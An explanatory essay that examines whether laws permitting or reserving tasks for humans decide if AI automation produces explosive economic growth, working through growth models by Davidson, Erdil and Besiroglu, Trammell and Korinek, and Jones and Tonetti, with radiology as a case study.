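# Whether government permission for automation determines if AI produces explosive economic growth

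## Explosive growth and the question of permission

Explosive growth means growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. That is about ten times today's rate. Many models of economic growth predict explosive growth once artificial intelligence (AI) can replace human labour, but most of them leave out governments and assume that machines do a job as soon as they are able to. Real governments license doctors, inspect factories and sometimes ban machines. How far the prediction holds depends on what automation governments allow, and on how many of them would have to allow it for growth to become explosive.

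Davidson (2021) used the 30% line in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 2.6 years. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, doubling every 35 years. Total world output has grown somewhat faster, at about 3%, because it also reflects population growth and poor countries catching up. China never sustained more than 10%, even while adopting technology that other countries had already developed. Over ten years, 3% growth adds about a third to output, while 30% growth multiplies it almost fourteenfold.

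Open Philanthropy's plain-language summary of the study illustrates the pace with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive only if gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Without the comparison to the earlier peak, a world that lost half its output in a disaster and then rebuilt would count as growing explosively.

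### Why labour sets the pace

An economy produces output from capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology. It can invest part of that output in more machines or in research that improves technology. Economists call an input accumulable if investing output increases it. *Explosive Growth from AI*, the research group Epoch AI's summary of a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, identifies labour as probably the only key input that investment cannot readily increase.

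Davidson uses laptops to explain why adding machines without adding workers gives diminishing returns, so that investment alone cannot keep pushing growth up. Suppose someone builds a billion excellent laptops and gives them to the workers who would gain most from them. Output rises. A second billion raises it by less. Once there are ten billion, another billion make almost no difference, because nobody is free to use them.

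Labour may once have been accumulable. In Davidson's preferred account, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up over thousands of years. Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier, which ended this feedback loop. The evidence for this account is thin in places. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly flat between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, and most papers on the very long run instead point to a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution. The laptop argument depends only on diminishing returns to machines, which standard models of growth since 1900 already contain, so it holds even if this history is wrong.

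If the machines include AI systems that can do whatever a person with a laptop can do, money can buy workers as well as equipment. Some of these workers do research that yields better chips and software, so each unit of spending then buys more workers than before. In many models the result is hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate rises as output rises and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Physical limits would prevent infinite output, but the models suggest that growth could pass 30% a year well before those limits matter.

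The requirement is steep, since Davidson has in mind AI that can replace people in most jobs, including frontier research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every task in production and research and people actually use them for all of it. Under partial automation, humans still do some tasks, for whatever reason.

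"For whatever reason" covers legal barriers as well as technical ones. Davidson's example is a cheese sandwich, which takes three steps: making the bread, making the cheese, and putting them together. If machines speed up the first two steps a thousandfold but a person still does the third by hand, the person's speed limits how many sandwiches get made. The third step is a bottleneck, a task that limits total output however well the other tasks go. The limit is the same whether robots can't assemble sandwiches or the law forbids them to. A model that treats every remaining human task as a technical problem will therefore predict that engineers can remove bottlenecks that only a change in the law can remove.

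### When a machine takes over a task

AI in late 2026 is capable enough for the distinction to matter in practice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that some abilities of AI models are still growing exponentially, though the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every four months. For the update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate. It grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% growth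 for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). India, the fastest-growing major economy, is expected to grow 7%.

A machine can take over a task only if it does the task well enough, using it is profitable, and the law allows it. If growth is slow despite impressive AI, any of these conditions could be unmet.

In radiology, the reading of medical scans, people are openly arguing about all three. In spring 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said that AI could already replace many radiologists if hospitals were "ready to do the regulatory challenge", according to *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that Katz also spoke of "major savings" on imaging. By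 his account, AI can do the work and would save money, and regulation is the remaining obstacle.

Radiologists called the remarks "dangerous" and "naive". Researchers at Stanford had found that AI imaging tools can make up diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. If the tools that hospitals would buy do this often, they cannot yet do the task, and a rule that keeps the radiologist costs the economy very little. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, because a hospital chief wants lower costs and a radiologist wants to keep working.

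The survival of an occupation is poor evidence that the law protects it, even when such a law exists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted in 2016 that machines would soon replace radiologists, but the number of radiologists in the United States has since grown. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes this growth to AI making radiologists more effective and therefore more in demand, which doesn't require a legal barrier.

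The conditions also affect one another. Suppose a regulator lets software read mammograms but requires a radiologist to sign every report. The hospital still has to pay the radiologist, so much of the saving disappears. From here on, a legally reserved task therefore means one that machines could do but that law or regulation requires a human to do or approve. Reading a mammogram is such a task only if Katz is right about what the machines can do.

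### Permission to develop, to use and to build

"Regulation of AI" covers several different powers. A government can restrict the development of AI, for example by limiting how much computation a company uses to train a model. It can restrict the use of AI for a particular task, such as diagnosing patients or judging court cases. Or it can withhold permission to build the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AI needs.

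A country can permit some of what explosive growth requires and block the rest. One country could host the world's best AI laboratories but still reserve medicine, law and driving for people. Another could allow machines to do every job but take fifteen years to approve a power line. Both could be called friendly to AI, but neither would meet the growth models' two conditions, that machines actually do the work and that investment produces more machines.

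Erdil and Besiroglu describe restrictions of the first two kinds. Governments could limit training runs above roughly 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, or interpret intellectual property law so that developers cannot get data. They could also bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a human supervises it, creating what Erdil and Besiroglu call an artificial bottleneck. The two still think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, partly because the potential gains are so large that governments would have strong reasons to let AI spread. They also argue that a lasting ban would eventually need surveillance on a scale no government has attempted, because training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper as methods and chips improve. The estimates they cite for computer vision have efficiency doubling every 9 to 16 months.

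The enforcement argument is good for AI development but much weaker for AI use. Hospitals and courts are visible and hold licences they can lose. A rule about who may sign a diagnosis gets no harder to enforce when chips get cheaper. For legally reserved tasks, then, the case depends mostly on the argument from incentives, that governments will give way because they would lose too much by refusing.

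### One country, or every country

Davidson also relies on incentives. One objection considered in the 2021 study is that several things might slow growth even with very capable AI: regulation of its use, the extraction and transport of materials, slow physical experiments, people's slowness to adjust, and limits nobody has thought of yet. Davidson replies that there will be huge incentives to remove such bottlenecks and that "if there's just one country that does this it would be sufficient". In support, Davidson notes that large economies have already grown at 10%, that people already run businesses that grow at 30%, and that some biological populations grow faster still.

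Davidson treats this as unsettled. He puts the probability that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth below 50%, calls the arguments on both sides inconclusive, and admits to having spent "very little time" on the issue. The one-country remark is only a sentence long, but it matters because, if it holds, most evidence about regulation in any particular country is irrelevant to the world total.

The sentence combines two claims, that at least one country will remove the obstacles and that one is enough, whatever the rest do. Davidson makes the same form of argument about taste, saying that if most people insist on human carers or priests but a single group does not, that group could grow explosively and eventually raise world growth. Both arguments rely on variety, because the more independent decisions there are, the less likely it is that all of them will be "no".

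A permissive country might also draw activity away from the others. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (September 2026) points out that production which needs little labour can move across borders more easily, so taxing or regulating AI in one place may send it to places with looser rules. The paper treats this as a danger for governments that want to keep humans in control of important decisions, but the same mobility supports Davidson's claim.

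In a reply posted on an online forum on 9 April 2025, one writer disputes that governments' incentives favour permitting automation. Growth brings governments tax revenue and contented voters, but governments also answer to organised groups, and some occupations are much better organised than others. People dislike losing their work even when they expect an income without it, and many attach their identity to it. So politically strong occupations may keep their jobs while machines replace everyone else. If the protected jobs are bottlenecks, perhaps in transport or manufacturing, a country could end up with mass unemployment and no boom to fund support for the unemployed. The writer puts the probability of this scenario below 50% but thinks it high enough to deserve discussion.

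The writer also concedes that obstruction could hold down world growth only if it succeeded in every jurisdiction, meaning every country, state, city or zone that sets its own rules on what machines may do. A single jurisdiction that let machines do the tasks growth depends on would be enough to prevent this, even if it were not well governed in other respects. The writer accepts that this strengthens Davidson's position.

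How far it tilts depends on whether countries decide independently, which neither of them examines closely. Erdil and Besiroglu say that holding AI back would generally take lasting global coordination. That seems right for a limit on training, where one defector can produce a model that others copy, but protecting jobs may not need any coordination. Doctors in France and Brazil can each lobby their own legislature, and if doctors are powerful nearly everywhere, a hundred countries refusing separately will have much the same effect as a treaty.

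The two positions differ partly in scope, since Davidson's concerns gross world product and the forum reply mostly concerns what happens inside a country that automates halfway. Both could be correct if one country grew explosively while its neighbours had unemployment without growth. The reply's example of a lone permissive country is Liechtenstein, whose boom might do little for anyone outside its borders. Its economy would also have to become very large before it noticeably raised gross world product.

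## Growth models that assume automation is allowed

The simplest model of an economy in which machines do everything is Y = AK, where Y is annual output, K is the stock of capital, and A is annual output per unit of capital. Labour does not appear because nobody needs to work. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek interpret A more concretely as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

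Suppose people invest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by sY − δK per year. Since Y equals AK, dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − δ. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate. This rate does not fall as the economy gets larger, because twice as many machines make twice as much output, which funds twice as many new machines. In Davidson's laptop example, by contrast, there were too few people to use the extra machines.

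An economy that invests 30% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year needs an A of 0.35 divided by 0.30, or about 1.17, to grow at 30%. Each $1 million of capital would have to produce about $1.17 million of goods and services a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock in 2019 at about $70 trillion and output at about $20 trillion, an output-to-capital ratio of 0.29. At that ratio, the economy would grow at 3.6%. Saving more would not close the gap, because 30% growth would require investing more than 120% of output.

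So explosive growth requires both taking people out of production and getting about four times as much output from each unit of capital as now. That increase is more plausible than it sounds, because today's ratio of output to capital comes from an economy where workers are scarce. A factory that runs one shift because it lacks staff would produce more with the same equipment if machine workers could run it around the clock. The gain in output per dollar invested across the whole economy depends on what a machine worker costs.

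### What a digital worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technological progress. Output depends on workers, who may be people or AI systems, and on other capital. A 1% increase in workers raises output by 0.7%, and a 1% increase in other capital raises it by 0.3%. The economy can invest in ordinary equipment or in computing hardware that runs more AI workers. Using American data for the remaining numbers, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s<sup>10/7</sup>, where s is the savings rate. This threshold is about $15,000 at a savings rate of 20%, $27,000 at 30% and $40,000 at 40%.

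Their estimate of the actual cost also comes to $15,000. They guess that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year. At the hardware prices they use, a dollar buys the capacity for about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year. A savings rate of 20%, which Western countries have reached in the past, is therefore just enough. In terms of Y = AK, a dollar invested in the best mix of AI workers and equipment would yield about $1.50 of output a year, five times the American ratio of output to capital in 2019.

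The result depends heavily on the guess about how much computation the brain performs. If it performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then look unlikely at current prices. They also report that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years. At that pace, a tenfold difference in cost disappears in a little over eight years, so guessing too low would mean that explosive growth comes later, not that it is ruled out.

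The cost of robots is a stronger objection. The $15,000 covers only computation, and an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. If every digital worker needed one, the required savings rate would exceed 80%. Many jobs don't require a robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but Erdil and Besiroglu find it difficult to predict by how much.

The model also holds the price of chips fixed, although an economy trying to build hundreds of millions of digital workers would bid that price up. It also neglects depreciation, even though the cost estimate assumes each chip runs for only three years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if capital loses about 30% of its value a year, the required savings rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

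Another difficulty is that digital workers are not consumers. When a human population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many people to feed and house at the old standard. If only human consumption counts, the output of digital workers has to make each existing person richer, which may be harder. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. But they don't strongly endorse the calculation, because it leaves out so much. Its most important number is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, so it is better evidence for a large jump in growth than for any particular rate.

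### Adding research

Once machines also do research, technology improves as the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AK<sup>β</sup>, where A now measures the level of technology and K includes the machines that do the work people used to do. The exponent β measures how much output rises when the economy adds machines without improving them. The usual argument for a β of 1 is that a second copy of every factory, office and data centre should double output. If the economy depends on something nobody can copy, such as land, β is lower.

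Research spending, I, improves technology, A, according to the equation (1/A) dA/dt ∝ A<sup>−φ</sup>I<sup>λ</sup>. The parameter φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much additional spending speeds up progress, which is less when researchers duplicate each other's work. If research spending keeps growing by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by λ/φ per cent a year, so only the ratio of the two parameters matters in the long run.

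If spending on machines and on research both grow by 1%, the machines add β per cent to output and the research adds λ/φ per cent. If these sum to more than 1%, output grows by a larger percentage than the investment that produced it, so the next round of investment can grow faster, and growth accelerates. This gives Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, λ/φ + β > 1.

For λ/φ they use 0.32, an estimate for the whole American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling the level of technology takes almost nine times the research effort. If machines do all the work, β is 1 and the sum of β and λ/φ is 1.32. β could then fall as far as 0.68 before acceleration stopped. In today's economy investment can add equipment but not workers, so β is only about 0.3 and the sum is about 0.62, well short of the 1 that acceleration requires.

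Even when the condition is met, growth can take decades to become explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the accelerating economy with the equation dY/dt = kY<sup>1.32</sup>. The growth rate is then kY<sup>0.32</sup>, which rises by about a quarter each time output doubles. Going from a growth rate of g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>2</sub> takes (1/g<sub>1</sub> − 1/g<sub>2</sub>)/0.32 years, so reaching 30% takes about 94 years from 3% and about 21 years from 10%. In their appendix, they derive a lower exponent, 2 − 1/1.32 or about 1.24, which lengthens these times to about 124 and 28 years.

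An economy that starts at 3% growth spends the first 73 of its 94 years growing at less than 10%. So ordinary research returns can't produce explosive growth within a decade or two of automation. That would require growth to jump when digital workers arrive, or returns in some part of research to be much higher than 0.32.

### Research sectors that feed one another

AI research may be such a part. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define r as the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The software estimates they cite include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. One attempt to adjust for everything relevant, including the computing power that experiments need, gives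 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology the recent figure is about 5, though they adjust it downwards because the easiest improvements have already been made and the current way of making chips is approaching physical limits.

Chip production works differently because it needs physical labour. If robots can build both chip factories and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many of each they can build, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

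These values add together. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, neither would accelerate by itself, but a system of AI researchers working on both would have an r of 1.2 and would accelerate. The note drew this rule from mathematical work that appeared in full the following year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, allow more software experiments, and better software can help design chips.

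The network contains a technological feedback loop, in which research sectors speed each other up, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is similar but applies to an economy with a single kind of research.

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek then ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. They automated software research completely and the other sectors by only 5%. Within six years, the simulated economy reached a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite in the model. The contrast with the 94 years above shows how much the timing depends on which returns to research one uses and how far they spread to the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues also find that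 bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. Laws that reserve tasks for people could prevent automation from advancing that fast.

### Automating production or automating research

Trammell and Korinek compare what happens when machines take over only production, only research, or both. They find that automating production leads to fast growth more dependably than automating research. Once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, rises above 1, enough machines can make up for any missing worker, and the economy behaves more and more like Y = AK. If human research also keeps raising A, the growth rate itself keeps rising. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

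People could in principle stop the acceleration by saving less as they grew richer. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, savings cannot fall fast enough to do this. They could only if people became less and less willing to postpone consumption as their consumption rose.

Automating only research, while people still make the goods, does much less if the economy-wide estimate of λ/φ, about one third, is right. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research funding. Lasting growth in technology therefore still requires a growing population, as it does today. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise technology growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

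Research could still surge temporarily. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Even a temporary surge of this size could speed up the invention of machines that automate production.

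The returns, λ/φ, may also be higher than one third. The average ability of human researchers has probably declined as the profession has grown, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best model. An estimate that removes this effect puts λ/φ at about 0.6. Estimates for software and semiconductors are above 1, and the claim that automating AI research alone would be enough depends on estimates this high.

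Other things could hold automated research back. If experiments have to be done in sequence, extra researchers will soon be waiting for results. Profits from innovation could also shrink, because a company earns money from a better process only until someone improves on it, and faster innovation shortens that period.

Trammell and Korinek see no sign of either kind of takeoff in the economic data. Growth is not rising, and information technology's share of the capital stock isn't surging. Updating the figures to 2025 did not change this. This is some evidence against a takeoff led by production, which would require a visible increase in factories and robots. It is weaker evidence against a takeoff led by research, which, according to the theory, would give little advance warning in economic statistics.

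### Infinite output and other reasons for distrust

Some critics distrust any model that predicts infinite output at a finite date. Davidson notes that one such model, a simple power law fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, reaches infinity by 2047.

Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that a model that fails as output nears infinity may still be informative long before then. In the worked example with an exponent of 1.32, growth passes 30% about ten years before the date when output becomes infinite, while output is still an ordinary finite number. Not all the models have such a date. In an earlier version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, where the growth rate rises forever but output stays finite, from a "Type II" explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time. Y = AK with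 a constant A produces neither, since output can grow at a steady 30% a year.

This answers the objection as stated, but a model also has to be believable when growth passes 30%. In the example that starts from 3% growth, output has increased about 1,300-fold by then. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the world could expand its built-up land roughly a hundredfold and its energy use roughly a thousandfold. If the need for land rose in proportion to output, an economy starting from today's growth rate would run out of land before growth became explosive. In the example that starts from 10%, output increases only about 31-fold, which is within both limits. The case for explosive growth is therefore much stronger if digital workers give the economy a fast start.

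Land could also slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work, and land and other natural resources earn a constant 5% of income, slightly more than they earn now. Growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times today, rather than accelerating without limit. If technology improved by 1.5% a year, output would grow at a little over 2% a year before automation and 30% after it.

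The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu, raises a more serious problem than infinite output. Y = AK requires the exponent on capital to be exactly 1. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually set in, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates toward infinite output. Trammell and Korinek's land example partly answers this, because growth remains very fast with an exponent of 0.95 and steady technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition doesn't require an exact value either, since it holds for any β above 0.68.

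But the room comes entirely from the 0.32, and according to the critique, that number should drift towards zero as AI workers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. The estimate comes from an economy with human researchers, and nobody has measured the returns to a research workforce a thousand times larger. If those returns did vanish and β were a little below 1, automation would bring a temporary burst of fast growth.

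The Foundation for American Innovation essay also argues that people can consume only so much, since even the rich have 24 hours in a day. It still predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but casts doubt on whether growth could reach 30% and stay there.

### Where the equations presuppose permission

None of these models contains a term for the law. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this most openly in their 2025 note, where they say that they consider only what is technologically likely, leaving aside regulation and cultural constraints, and that the real chance of acceleration is lower. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss regulation at length, but as an objection to the models rather than as part of them. Permission enters the models through the parameter values economists choose.

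The savings rate s, for instance, is the share of output that becomes working machines, which can be less than the share people set aside. Suppose planning authorities refuse permits for half of all projects and the money goes unspent. The economy that would have invested 30% of its output and grown at 30% then invests 15% and grows at 12.5%.

Slow permits reduce growth even if every project eventually goes ahead. Erdil and Besiroglu model delays by letting investment follow savings with a lag, and describe the effect of a few years' lag as minor, but under their equation it is substantial. An economy that would grow at 30% without delay grows at about 24% if the average lag is one year, 19% if it is three years and 16% if it is five. With a lag of fifteen years, the time it took to approve a power line in the earlier example of a half-permissive country, growth is about 11%. That would still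 be faster than China ever sustained, but well below the explosive threshold. To reach 30% despite the delays, the economy would have to save more or get more output from each machine.

The figure for output per unit of capital assumes that AI is allowed in production. Machines can produce 1.17 times their value each year only if their owners are allowed to use them wherever they produce most. The digital-worker model counts people and AI systems as a single labour force, so no jobs are reserved for people.

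That model can accommodate some regulation. A tax on AI workers, or compulsory insurance against their mistakes, raises the cost of each one. At a savings rate of 30%, growth stays at 30% or more as long as a digital worker costs no more than about $27,000, so regulation could add roughly $12,000 to the cost of one that takes $15,000 to build. But a rule that a licensed professional must approve the work brings back an input that investment cannot increase, and cheaper hardware cannot make up for it.

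Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines able to do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. But profitability is not enough when the law reserves a task for people. A hospital that needs a radiologist's signature cannot replace its radiologists, however much they earn.

The research parameters assume that people are allowed to develop AI and experiment with it. An estimate of λ/φ measures how much progress research spending produces when researchers can run the experiments they want. If a regulator requires drug trials to proceed one phase at a time, or requires a human scientist to supervise every laboratory, more AI researchers will speed up only the work between those steps. Software research needs few such approvals, so fully automating it, as in the 2026 simulation, requires little permission from most governments unless they restrict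 AI training itself. The 5% automation in other sectors may require more, depending on which sectors and tasks are automated.

Permission may matter more in some industries than in others. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines replace labour only in producing more capital, in mines, power plants and robot factories for example, while people keep working in consumer services. The capital stock can then grow explosively even though most workers keep their jobs. If capital earns a third of the income in the consumer sector, consumption grows a third as fast as the capital stock, so 30% growth in capital would bring 10% growth in consumption. Trammell and Korinek call this an edge case because it requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in consumer services to be exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower, consumption can grow only as fast as technology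 makes the remaining human workers more productive. If it is higher, labour's share of income falls towards zero as machines accumulate.

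## Growth models in which some tasks stay with humans

In Davidson's cheese-sandwich example, the gain from automation depends on what happens to the people whose work machines take over. Suppose a shop employs a baker, a cheesemaker and an assembler, and machines take over everything except assembly, which the law reserves for people. The shop can make three times as many sandwiches if the baker and the cheesemaker both switch to assembly, but only as many as before if assembly requires a licence that neither can get. From then on, output grows only as fast as people get better at assembling sandwiches, however good the machines become.

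Tripling output is a level effect, a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. A large enough level effect can still produce explosive growth for a while if it arrives quickly.

### From a sandwich to an economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy in which people can partly make up for a scarce service by using more of something else. Production consists of many tasks, each done by people or by machines, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. In later slides on the model, Charles Jones (2025) describes AI as the latest stage of a process that began more than 200 years ago with textile looms and steam engines. In this account, whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" limits growth.

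Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. When machines make most goods cheaper, people buy more of them but spend less on them in total, so a growing share of income goes to things that still take human time, such as a haircut or a nurse's visit. Progress in the fastest-improving parts of the economy then adds less and less to total growth, because those parts make up a shrinking share of spending. Erdil and Besiroglu note that this helps explain how growth stayed steady through a long history of automation. The model still allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

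### How much a remaining human share costs

Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple version of the task model to calculate the level effect. Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and let I<sub>i</sub> be the input, such as working time, that goes into task i. Output is

Y = A(∫ I<sub>i</sub><sup>ρ</sup> di)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where A is productivity and ρ, a negative number, sets how badly a neglected task holds back the rest. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

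At first, people do everything. The best they can do is spread their total input I evenly, which gives Y = AI. Now let machines take over all but a share f of the tasks, so cheaply that the input to those tasks is practically unlimited. Because ρ is negative, raising an enormous input to the power ρ gives almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum and no longer limit output. Everyone moves into the remaining tasks, each of which now gets I/f. Output becomes

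Y = A(f × (I/f)<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup> = AI × f<sup>(1−ρ)/ρ</sup>

If ρ = −1, the exponent is −2, so output rises 100-fold when a tenth of tasks are left to humans and only 4-fold when half are.

For growth to average 30% a year, the 100-fold rise has to happen within about 17 years and the 4-fold rise within about five. Spread over 50 years, even the 100-fold rise would average less than 10% a year. Growth could still exceed 30% in single years if much of the gain came at once. After the automation is complete, though, growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do.

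The calculation assumes that anyone who loses a job can take up a reserved one and do it equally well. If only the people already in the reserved occupations may do the work, each remaining task keeps its original input I, the sum is f × I<sup>ρ</sup>, and output rises by a factor of only f<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With a tenth of tasks reserved and ρ = −1, output rises 10-fold instead of 100-fold.

Between these extremes, output is proportional to the number of people in the reserved occupations, so doubling the number in each would turn the 10-fold gain into a 20-fold one. The number of places in medical schools could therefore matter as much as the list of tasks that only doctors may do. Aptitude matters too, since most lorry drivers could not become surgeons even if entry to surgery were unrestricted.

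The elasticity makes an equally large difference. Erdil and Besiroglu base ρ on estimates of how easily machines replace labour in the American economy, which put the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. They calculate that output would rise massively unless ρ were below −2, which they consider perhaps implausible. But Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3. The table compares this elasticity with the 0.5 used above.

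| Share of tasks left to humans | Elasticity 0.5, free entry | Elasticity 0.5, no entry | Elasticity 0.3, free entry | Elasticity 0.3, no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 5% | 400-fold | 20-fold | 72-fold | 3.6-fold |

Jones and Tonetti have a good reason for the lower number. When machines become cheaper, firms also automate more tasks, which makes machines and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are therefore upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks. The average in one review of this literature is 0.3, though other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business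 income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument for explosive growth weaker than the ones that assume full automation. One problem is that it assumes unlimited input to the automated tasks. If machines supplied only ten times the original input, the 100-fold gain would shrink to 10-fold, and with a hundred times the input it would be about 53-fold. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. They also have no good estimate of f, and see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be below 25%.

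### When fast growth would arrive

The formula gives the size of the gain but not its timing. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti simulate the timing in a model where a firm gives each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Research also consists of tasks, so automation speeds up research, which improves machines, which then take over more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model to American history. In the March 2026 version of their paper, machines in private business have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. In computer manufacturing the gap is 9.5 points. They assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year. The share of tasks done by machines rises from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

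That last series is the weakest part of the evidence. Jones and Tonetti produced it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation had proceeded at half the rate they measured, their lower estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that automation would raise output in 2060 to 19% above its old trend, but by March the figure for income per person was 13%.

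One of their historical calculations resembles a legal ban on further automation. They freeze the set of automated tasks in 1950 and let machines keep improving at the tasks they already did. This removes 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023. Productivity would have risen by about 12% instead of more than doubling. The calculation assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly. Under a real ban, they would have had less reason to invent machines for forbidden tasks, though they might have worked harder on machines for permitted ones.

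Jones and Tonetti compare a future with full automation to one in which people always do 3% of tasks. Under full automation, growth eventually explodes. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth in income per person eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Labour's share of income then rises towards 100%, because human work is the only thing still scarce.

However, if machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, the two scenarios are indistinguishable for 75 years, with growth reaching only 2.5% by 2075 in both. A third scenario, in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, looks the same over that period.

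If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth in the March version passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040. Even this version is slower than many AI researchers forecast, because the remaining human tasks hold output back until nearly all of them are automated. Yet the simulated economy already grows faster than the real one, starting at more than 4% a year, while Trammell and Korinek found no rise in growth in the data up to 2025.

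In the scenario with 3% left over, people keep the tasks at which machines are worst, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night. Laws don't follow that order, and a legislature might reserve reading medical scans or driving lorries, which machines could do long before they could run a kindergarten. Such a law begins to hold back output as soon as the machines are ready and cheaper than people, so the long delay in the scenario doesn't show that laws reserving tasks for people would have little effect for decades.

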